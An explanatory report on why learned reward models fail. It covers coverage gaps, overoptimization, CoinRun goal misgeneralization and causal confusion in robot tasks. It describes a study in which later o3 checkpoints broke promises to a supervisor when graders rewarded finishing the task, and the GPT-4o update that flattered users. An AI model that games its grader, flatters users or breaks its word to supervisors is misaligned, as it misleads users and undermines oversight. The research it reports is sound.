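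A learning algorithm doesn't need to see every combination if each feature adds its own amount to the reward. It then has 30 weights to learn, and each feature appears in half the examples. Missing combinations matter when features interact. Two medicines can be harmless separately and dangerous together. A thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. For a combination that isn't in the data, the algorithm's inductive bias determines the score. If each medicine always appeared in good responses, the algorithm may well score the dangerous pair highly.

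Some situations don't exist yet when developers collect the data. Like the lava missing from Alice's maps, a medicine approved next year has zero probability of appearing in this year's requests, so collecting more of them won't add it.

People and their standards can change too. *TPO* (2026) describes a benchmark that changes the mix of user groups, the wording of the prompts and the criterion for a good response between training and test. The six groups range from 40% to 3% of the training examples but are equally common in the test, so the smallest group's weight in the average error rises from 3% to about 17%. The criterion for a good response also shifts from one emotion towards another, and more comparisons made under the old criterion can't reveal the new one.

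### Which gaps matter

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works out how much coverage is enough when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A comparison provides evidence only about features on which the two responses differ. If x is the vector of those differences for one comparison, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the dataset. Σ is large in directions where the paired responses often differ and small in directions where they rarely do.

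Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a suitably cautious policy falls short of the best one by at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on how large the rewards can be. φ* is the average of the features of the best policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference point, such as the features of a typical response. The last factor measures coverage, and the coverage condition is that it must not be too large.

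Suppose there is a single feature, and the options differ in it, by one unit, in only a share f of the n comparisons. Then Σ is f, and the coverage factor is 1/√f for a best policy one unit from the reference point. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(fn), where fn is the number of comparisons whose options differ in the feature. If only one comparison in 10,000 is of this kind, a million comparisons tighten the bound only as much as a hundred that all are.

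If the algorithm is cautious about options that the data barely cover, the data need to cover only what the best policy does and can omit any number of bad options. Without that caution, learning can fail even with a very large dataset.

Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that we can adapt to the hospital. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for blocking the emergency lift and 0.1 for knocking before it enters a ward. It can do either, both or neither, and the best choice is to knock and not block the lift. In all but one of the comparisons, the robot blocks the lift in both options and knocks in only one. The remaining comparison is between blocking the lift without knocking and doing neither.

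As the dataset grows, the estimated value of knocking becomes very precise, but the value of blocking the lift still depends on one answer. With a reward difference of 1, that answer is wrong 27% of the time. The fitted reward is then higher for blocking the lift, and the robot loses 1 unit of reward by doing so. The average loss is about 0.27 for very large datasets. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

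In this example, the number of comparisons about the lift stays at one while the rest of the dataset grows. If instead one comparison in a million were about the lift, a hundred million comparisons would include about a hundred about the lift, and the problem would nearly disappear. More data can therefore cover situations that are rare in the data source, but not ones that never appear in it.

The theorem also assumes that the developers know the features in advance, whereas neural networks learn their own. For rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, the bound includes an error term that doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove that term.

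### How training moves away from its data

Coverage depends on both what the dataset contains and what the system will do. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) defines coverage as a relation between two policies. A dataset may cover almost everything a language model writes before training, but training changes what the model writes. It favours responses with high learned rewards, including some that score highly only because the learned reward is wrong.

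Suppose one response in 10,000 has an odd format that the reward model overrates by 10, and all other scores are correct. The average squared error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is only 0.1. If software generates 10,000 responses to each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, at least one response will have the odd format 63% of the time. If true rewards vary by much less than 10, the software will return a response with that format whenever there is one. The scores of the returned responses will be too high by 6.3 on average, or 63 times the typical error.

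*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this effect using a coverage coefficient, which it calls an amplification factor. One standard version measures how many times more often the optimised system produces a response than the data contain it, averaged over the responses the system produces. In the example, this comes to about 4,000. A general inequality limits the error's growth to a factor of the square root of the coefficient, which is 63, so the example is as bad as the inequality allows. If the system produces something that the data could never contain, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit the error. The paper assumes that this doesn't happen.

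More data would help here. A million responses would include about a hundred with the odd format, probably enough for the reward model to learn the format's true value. But software that searches through a million responses can find errors that occur once in a million. To cover such errors, the dataset has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of responses searched.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they had a large reward model with 6 billion parameters label pairs of responses instead, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then optimise a language model against a small reward model and check the result with the large one.

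The reward from the large model first rose and then fell, even as the learned reward continued to rise. When the software chose the best of N responses, the reward from the large model followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For the best of N responses, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

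They attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of its training data. If longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

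More comparisons reduced the problem in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but beyond that, all of them improved as the dataset grew. Training on four times as many comparisons also worked much better than training on the same ones four times, which had no effect on the final reward. The researchers could not find an equally simple formula for the effect of dataset size.

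### What each further comparison adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for that effect. In their model, each of a large set of possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset consists of M comparisons, each between two responses, and whoever selects the pairs doesn't know the rewards or which prompt will arrive.

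The original policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy picks after seeing the comparisons. K is the most that it may diverge from the original policy, on the same measure as before. Aouad and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average gain over μ is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. K matters because a policy that stays close to the original can't be very selective. It can concentrate on roughly the best one in e^K of the original policy's responses, and on a bell curve those are at most about σ√(2K) above the mean. A K of 8, for example, lets the policy choose the best of about 3,000 responses.

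The other term comes from the data. Rewards are independent, so labels on other responses provide no information about a response that doesn't appear in any comparison. Its expected reward is still μ, and choosing it adds nothing to the average gain. All the gain therefore comes from relevant responses in the dataset. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant.

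The rest of the proof limits how good the best of these can be. Let Z be how far the best relevant response in the dataset is above μ, or 0 if none is above it. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

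If p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling rises very slowly:

| Comparisons (M) | Highest possible average gain |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | 4.2σ |
| 13 million | 5σ |
| 3.3 billion | 6σ |

The first 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by 1.9σ. Going from 5σ to 6σ takes about 245 times as many comparisons, because very good responses are so rare on a bell curve.

No algorithm could beat this ceiling within the model, since the proof allows the policy to use the comparisons in any way, but a policy can get fairly close. If labellers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses (774 for 300,000 comparisons), the best policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the dataset and K are both large. Random Bradley-Terry labelling errors don't change this conclusion, although small datasets then do worse.

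The most pessimistic assumption is that rewards are independent. Real reward models generalise, so a comparison between two polite refusals is also evidence about other refusals. The mathematical model represents all this overlap with a single number, p, and a network that generalises well could exceed a ceiling calculated with a low p. We therefore can't conclude from the mathematical model alone that real systems improve this slowly.

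### An experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with real language models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model labelled the resulting 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

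The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Each small reward model selected the response it scored highest among N, and the large model then scored that response to give its true reward. The recorded result was the highest average true reward at any N. A second test reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

They then fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. R² is the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. These are four of their ten settings:

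| Small reward model | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best of N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best of N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best of N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. The predicted √log M fit only slightly better in most settings, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. On either curve, each doubling of the dataset adds no more than the one before. Although the networks could generalise from one response to another, they improved about as slowly as the model with independent rewards predicts. The distribution of true rewards wasn't exactly bell-shaped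 for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the fit doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

The experiment covers a favourable case, because the same reward generated the labels and scored the results. In the noisy version, 34% of the labels were wrong, but the errors were random. The experiment did not include labellers who were flattered, missed an error message or disagreed about what counts as good. With human labels, the curve would at best show progress towards whatever reward explains the labels, which may not be the intended one. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

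The test was favourable in other ways too. The new prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, with a similar mix of topics. The researchers also chose the best N using the true reward, which a developer can't do. The 300,000 comparisons covered only 1,000 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is of a certain kind, there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 prompts include none of that kind.

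An average gain is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A loss of 1,000σ in one use in a million would lower the average by 0.001σ, which is too small to see on these curves.

### Where larger datasets have helped

Larger datasets have produced much better reward models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons, which they made from votes on StackExchange answers. They measured how the loss on other tests changed as the training data grew.

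On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent ones that contain a factual error or miss the question, the loss fell steadily for every model size. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming problems, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones. The smallest model didn't improve on any.

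On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, more training data didn't help models of any size, and the loss levelled off early or even rose. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, because their models gave less credit for length as training went on, while some of the judges still favoured long answers. Controlling for style improved the largest model's results, but it didn't explain why more data brought no improvement.

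The change in how the models treated length is good evidence that more data helps. In most of the forum comparisons, people preferred the longer answer. Early in training, a model predicted these preferences with 82% accuracy, but it was only 57% accurate when people preferred the shorter answer. As the amount of data grew, its accuracy on the shorter-answer cases rose logarithmically, while its accuracy on the longer-answer cases held steady. Training on the shorter-answer cases pushed the model to use better predictors than length, but this took many such cases.

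*WorldPM* also contains strong evidence that reward models can generalise beyond what their data cover. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 800,000 comparisons from all of StackExchange and another on 800,000 from its mathematics forum alone. On a test of general human preferences, the models scored 62.8% and 62.9% respectively, so many of the qualities people look for in a mathematical answer seem to matter elsewhere too. A model trained on 800,000 comparisons from Reddit scored only 55.1% on the same test, so the source of the data mattered a great deal even when the number of comparisons was the same.

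Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of data quantity from that of data quality in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons and used human labellers and language models to select and correct 26 million of them. Their main reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. When the worse answer had the more attractive style, their model still picked the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the earlier one.

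In a trial with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncorrected comparisons didn't improve on the starting model. Adding corrected ones helped throughout, and about 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the full 16 million, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each comparison, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. The method also improved coverage directly by searching the pool for comparisons similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

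Sometimes the number of comparisons isn't the main limit. In *CDRRM* (2026), a language model learns to write criteria for judging each response. The system scored 85.6 on average with 1,000 training examples and 86.0 with 12,000. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on one fixed dataset, and all ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, the best model reached 0.84 without any new comparisons.

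All these scores depend on which tests the researchers chose, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that tests from the same source as the training data don't show whether a reward model works elsewhere. Results on different tests can also move in opposite directions. *WorldPM* reports results for 7-billion-parameter models trained separately on three standard datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The model trained on the largest dataset did best on a test of general human preferences, but on one test of whether a reward model prefers harmless responses, scores fell from 72.7 to 69.7 to 62.9 as dataset size increased. The datasets come from different sources, so their size may not have caused the decline, but having over a hundred times as many comparisons didn't prevent it.

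## Why can a wrong reward pass its tests before deployment?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they held out of its training. They might collect 100,000 comparisons, train on 90,000 and check how many of the other 10,000 the model predicts correctly. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on this test. But the held-out comparisons come from the same data source as the rest, so two rewards that fit that source equally well get the same score, however large the test is.

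### What a held-out test measures

Suppose labellers want a medical assistant to give accurate answers. Each pair in the dataset contains one accurate answer, which cites a source, and one inaccurate answer, which doesn't. One reward function gives 1 for accuracy and another gives 1 for citing a source. Both functions give every answer in the dataset the same score, so if labellers choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, both correctly predict 73% of the held-out choices. The difference appears only when a language model trained on the citation reward attaches citations to wrong answers.

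The citation reward can pass even if the inaccurate answer sometimes has the citation. If this happens in one pair in a thousand, the 10,000 held-out pairs include about ten such pairs. They lower the citation reward's accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, much less than the standard error of about 0.44 points. Scoring those ten pairs separately might reveal the problem, but the developers would first have to suspect that the reward depends on citations.

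*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that do about equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy can't reliably choose between them. It also warns that a good result on a new kind of data can be accidental, because one of the many models that fit the training data may happen to suit the new data.

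### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

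Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this. Even levels with the coin elsewhere can give a misleading score, because an agent may touch the coin on its way past. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

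Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows inductive bias more directly. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had given no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

Two parts of one agent can even learn different things from the same experience. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another, the critic, predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward beside the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on its predictions. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic predicted the most reward.

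The researchers created this failure by fixing the coin's position, so the experiment can't show how often such coincidences occur in ordinary training. The reward was also correct throughout, but the agent learned the wrong policy. The same difficulty arises when a reward model must infer from examples which feature the labellers care about.

In the same experiment, putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. The amount of variation needed depends on the task, and developers have to know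 what to vary.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested learned rewards on three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. They generated trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones, then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. They trained the reward models on 52,326 comparisons and tested them on another 1,770 from separate trajectories.

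| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low success rates. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 on that reward, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward. On the true reward, they averaged −27 and 129 respectively. Training had therefore produced a policy that scored very well on the learned reward but badly on the true one.

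Let x be the position of the feeding robot's spoon relative to the patient's mouth, in centimetres, with negative numbers in front of the face and positive numbers behind it. A good reward is highest when x is 0. Most of the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where moving from −20 to −10 both increases x and brings the spoon closer to the mouth. A reward that increases with x therefore ranks most of the recorded trajectories correctly, but it also scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the head.

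In the reaching task, high speed was slightly associated with high reward in the data. The robot folded its arm and spun it much faster than any arm in the data, so this slight association produced a large learned reward. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in its tests, but those tests included no arm spinning that fast.

Higher test accuracy didn't reliably mean better behaviour. In experiments with noisy labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

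Strict ambiguity only partly explains these failures. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot and slightly raised test accuracy, so the data did contain some evidence against the wrong reward. In the itch task, neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers gave the reward model an extra input showing whether a scratch had succeeded, even though this could in principle be computed from its other inputs. The network's inductive bias favoured simple patterns involving a few variables over the more complicated rule for detecting a successful scratch.

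Tien and colleagues didn't have to plant a misleading feature, so their evidence on this point is stronger than CoinRun's. But they chose tasks that show the problem, so we can't infer from their results how common it is. The labels came from a formula, the reward models were small, and each dataset was fixed before the policy trained on the learned reward. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes could reveal failures such as a spinning arm or a misplaced spoon.

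### When the policy passes but the reward doesn't

A wrong reward can also go unnoticed when developers collect comparisons during training. The policy and the reward model then develop together, and developers may judge the reward by how well the final policy behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test, freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

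One of the researchers' environments has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The original policy soon stays there, so the comparisons contain little evidence about the outside room, and the reward model can mistakenly give some places outside a very high score. The original policy doesn't collect that score because it stays inside. But this environment is small enough for the researchers to calculate the new policy directly from the learned reward, and that policy may go outside for the high score. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward.

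In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's training from one million to eight million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the learned reward did worse. The researchers suggest that a better policy fills the dataset with good running and leaves few examples of how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy needs. Developers who judged the rewards only by the original policy's performance would have chosen the one that was worse for training new policies.

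The same change had no significant effect in the simpler environments, so this result is not a general rule about longer training. The researchers also used synthetic labels and simple true rewards, and they note that similar failures in harder tasks may have other causes. A reward needs to pass this test if a developer plans to reuse it with a new policy, but it may not need to if the developer only wants the original policy in its original environment.

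### Agreement that disappears under optimisation

*Helping or Herding?* looked for the same problem in language models, using real human preferences for two of its three tasks. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the sample of text it sees. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

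On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Similar accuracy at predicting held-out labels therefore did not show that the models would train similar systems.

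A common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models so that one model's mistake counts for less. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room environment, averaging five reward models removed the problem, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. In the summarisation task, *Helping or Herding?* measured how often the selected summary beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model:

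| What selected the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretrained copy | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretrained copies | 90% |

An ensemble of reward models only helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates answers in list form by 1, and each also has an independent error with a typical size of 1. Averaging the five reduces the independent error to about 0.45, and averaging a hundred such models reduces it to 0.1, but both averages still overrate lists by 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward, including any error they share.

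The members of the ensembles still shared some errors. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors. The researchers suggest that the members' scores differ when a decision is close, but that far from their data the members can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

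The choice of judge also affected the results. A larger, more accurate judge can still share the errors it is used to detect, and the larger reward model had trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. When the researchers used a separate language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, they found more cases where further training made the responses worse.

No one introduced these failures deliberately, and the preferences came from real people, so this is better evidence about ordinary training than CoinRun is. But other models scored the results, and the reward models were small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's systems.

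### Where the choice comes from

Reward models usually start as language models, so they keep associations from their earlier training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Two of these models shared a developer and preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

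To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, and the Llama-based ones favoured words about individual achievement. The difference narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training on about 77,000 comparisons.

Adding about 100,000 comparisons or more from another source made the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models small. A difference remained for models based on Qwen, a third family of language models. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

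One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is an obvious mistake. The experiment shows that the starting model can influence a learned reward on questions the comparisons don't settle. A developer who compares reward models only by overall accuracy could choose between these values without noticing.

### A thousand comparisons against 26 million

Inductive bias also determines how broadly a reward model generalizes from narrow data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with two Skywork reward models that had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. They trained each model further on 1,000 comparisons from one domain, either medical or financial advice, and labelled the harmful answer in every pair as the better one.

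These labels fit both a narrow rule, that harmful medical advice is better, and a broad one, that harmful advice of any kind is better. The researchers tested the models on 799 pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs. Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical advice, it did so in 86% of pairs from the other seven domains. After training on financial advice instead, it did so in 97% of pairs from the domains it hadn't trained on.

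The medically trained model would have done very well on a held-out test with the same reversed labels, because it scored the harmful answer higher in 99% of new medical pairs. A broad benchmark might not have revealed the reversal either. On RewardBench 2, which covers skills such as mathematics and factual accuracy as well as safety, the model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both scores were still above the 77.9 of the other, unmodified reward model. The safety score fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points respectively, but the reversal was still much less visible there than on the advice pairs.

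Puri and Prakash also trained a model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better, to check whether any extra training would have the same effect. This model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, so the harmful content accounts for most of the change. The politer answers also tended to be more reassuring and less specific, which may explain some of the 9.5%.

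The broad rule was weaker on pairs written for eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The two retrained models scored the harmful answer higher only 17% and 37% of the time. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once and didn't train a policy on the altered rewards. They also reversed every label on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how far the effects of a few accidental errors in a large dataset would spread. It does show that a reward model trained on millions of comparisons can still generalize from a later, narrow batch instead of treating it as an exception.

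Rewording an answer is a much smaller change than moving to a new domain, but it can also reverse a reward model's choice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took comparisons about harmlessness that four reward models had got right and searched for rewordings that kept the meaning of both answers but reversed the choice. It found them for between 31% and 53% of the comparisons, depending on the model. A held-out test uses only the wording in the dataset, so it can count a choice as correct even if a synonym would reverse it. Ordinary rephrasing would probably reverse fewer choices, because these rewordings were chosen to cause reversals.

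### When the test and the training reward the same wrong aim

In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to show what the agent had learned, but some pairs of aims are much harder to tell apart. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, its outputs are scored by a grader, which is a program or another model. The language model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims lead to the same outputs and scores.

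*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to test whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders reward double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If the first copy then writes double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

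The opposing preference is essential because early versions of the experiment gave only the grader's preference, and a model could infer that users probably wanted the same thing. A change in its code therefore didn't show whom it was trying to please. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

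They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. They also replaced quotation marks with a more consequential choice, in which a model promises a supervisor not to do something and then can't finish its task without breaking the promise.

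| Saved version | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what graders reward. The late version was therefore honest mainly when it had learned that honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a similar pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports.

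An ordinary honesty test could fail to distinguish the late version from a model that keeps its promises for other reasons. If the late version predicts that the test will reward honesty, it will probably behave honestly and get the same score.

A wider range of training tasks may not help as it did in CoinRun, because the grader supplies the reward in every task. A model that correctly predicts the grader's scores can get the highest score whether or not its goal is to satisfy users. When the scores conflict with what users want, training rewards the model for following the grader. Developers can make these conflicts less frequent by improving the grader, but its scores still won't distinguish a model whose goal is to satisfy users from one whose goal is a high score.

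Højmark and colleagues created the conflict between graders and developers on purpose, so their percentages measure what these versions did when the two disagreed, not how often graders and developers disagree in practice. The invented documents may also have done more than change the model's beliefs. Reading either set made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The results cover coding and a few honesty tests on unfinished versions of one model, and the researchers don't extend them to models that have had safety training.

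## Has this happened in systems people use?

Researchers set up most of the failures described so far to study them. Developers have also found reward failures in released products, and some have published accounts of them. These developers can see training data and test results that outsiders can't, but their explanations of the cause are still partly inference.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

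In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

OpenAI first trains a model on ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

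An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If engineers move 15% of the weight to the thumbs signal, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 points. Two such changes would each pass if tested separately, but together they give the thumbs signal 30% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points.

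The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) during hands-on testing. No pre-launch evaluation measured it either. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and launched the update.

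The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen problems in early use, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

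### What more ratings would have done

If users tend to rate flattering answers above equally accurate frank ones, collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. Extra ratings would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the flattering answers.

A larger A/B test would have had the same weakness, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and so partly measure what the new signal rewarded. Like held-out comparisons, a test drawn from the same source as the training data contains that source's errors.

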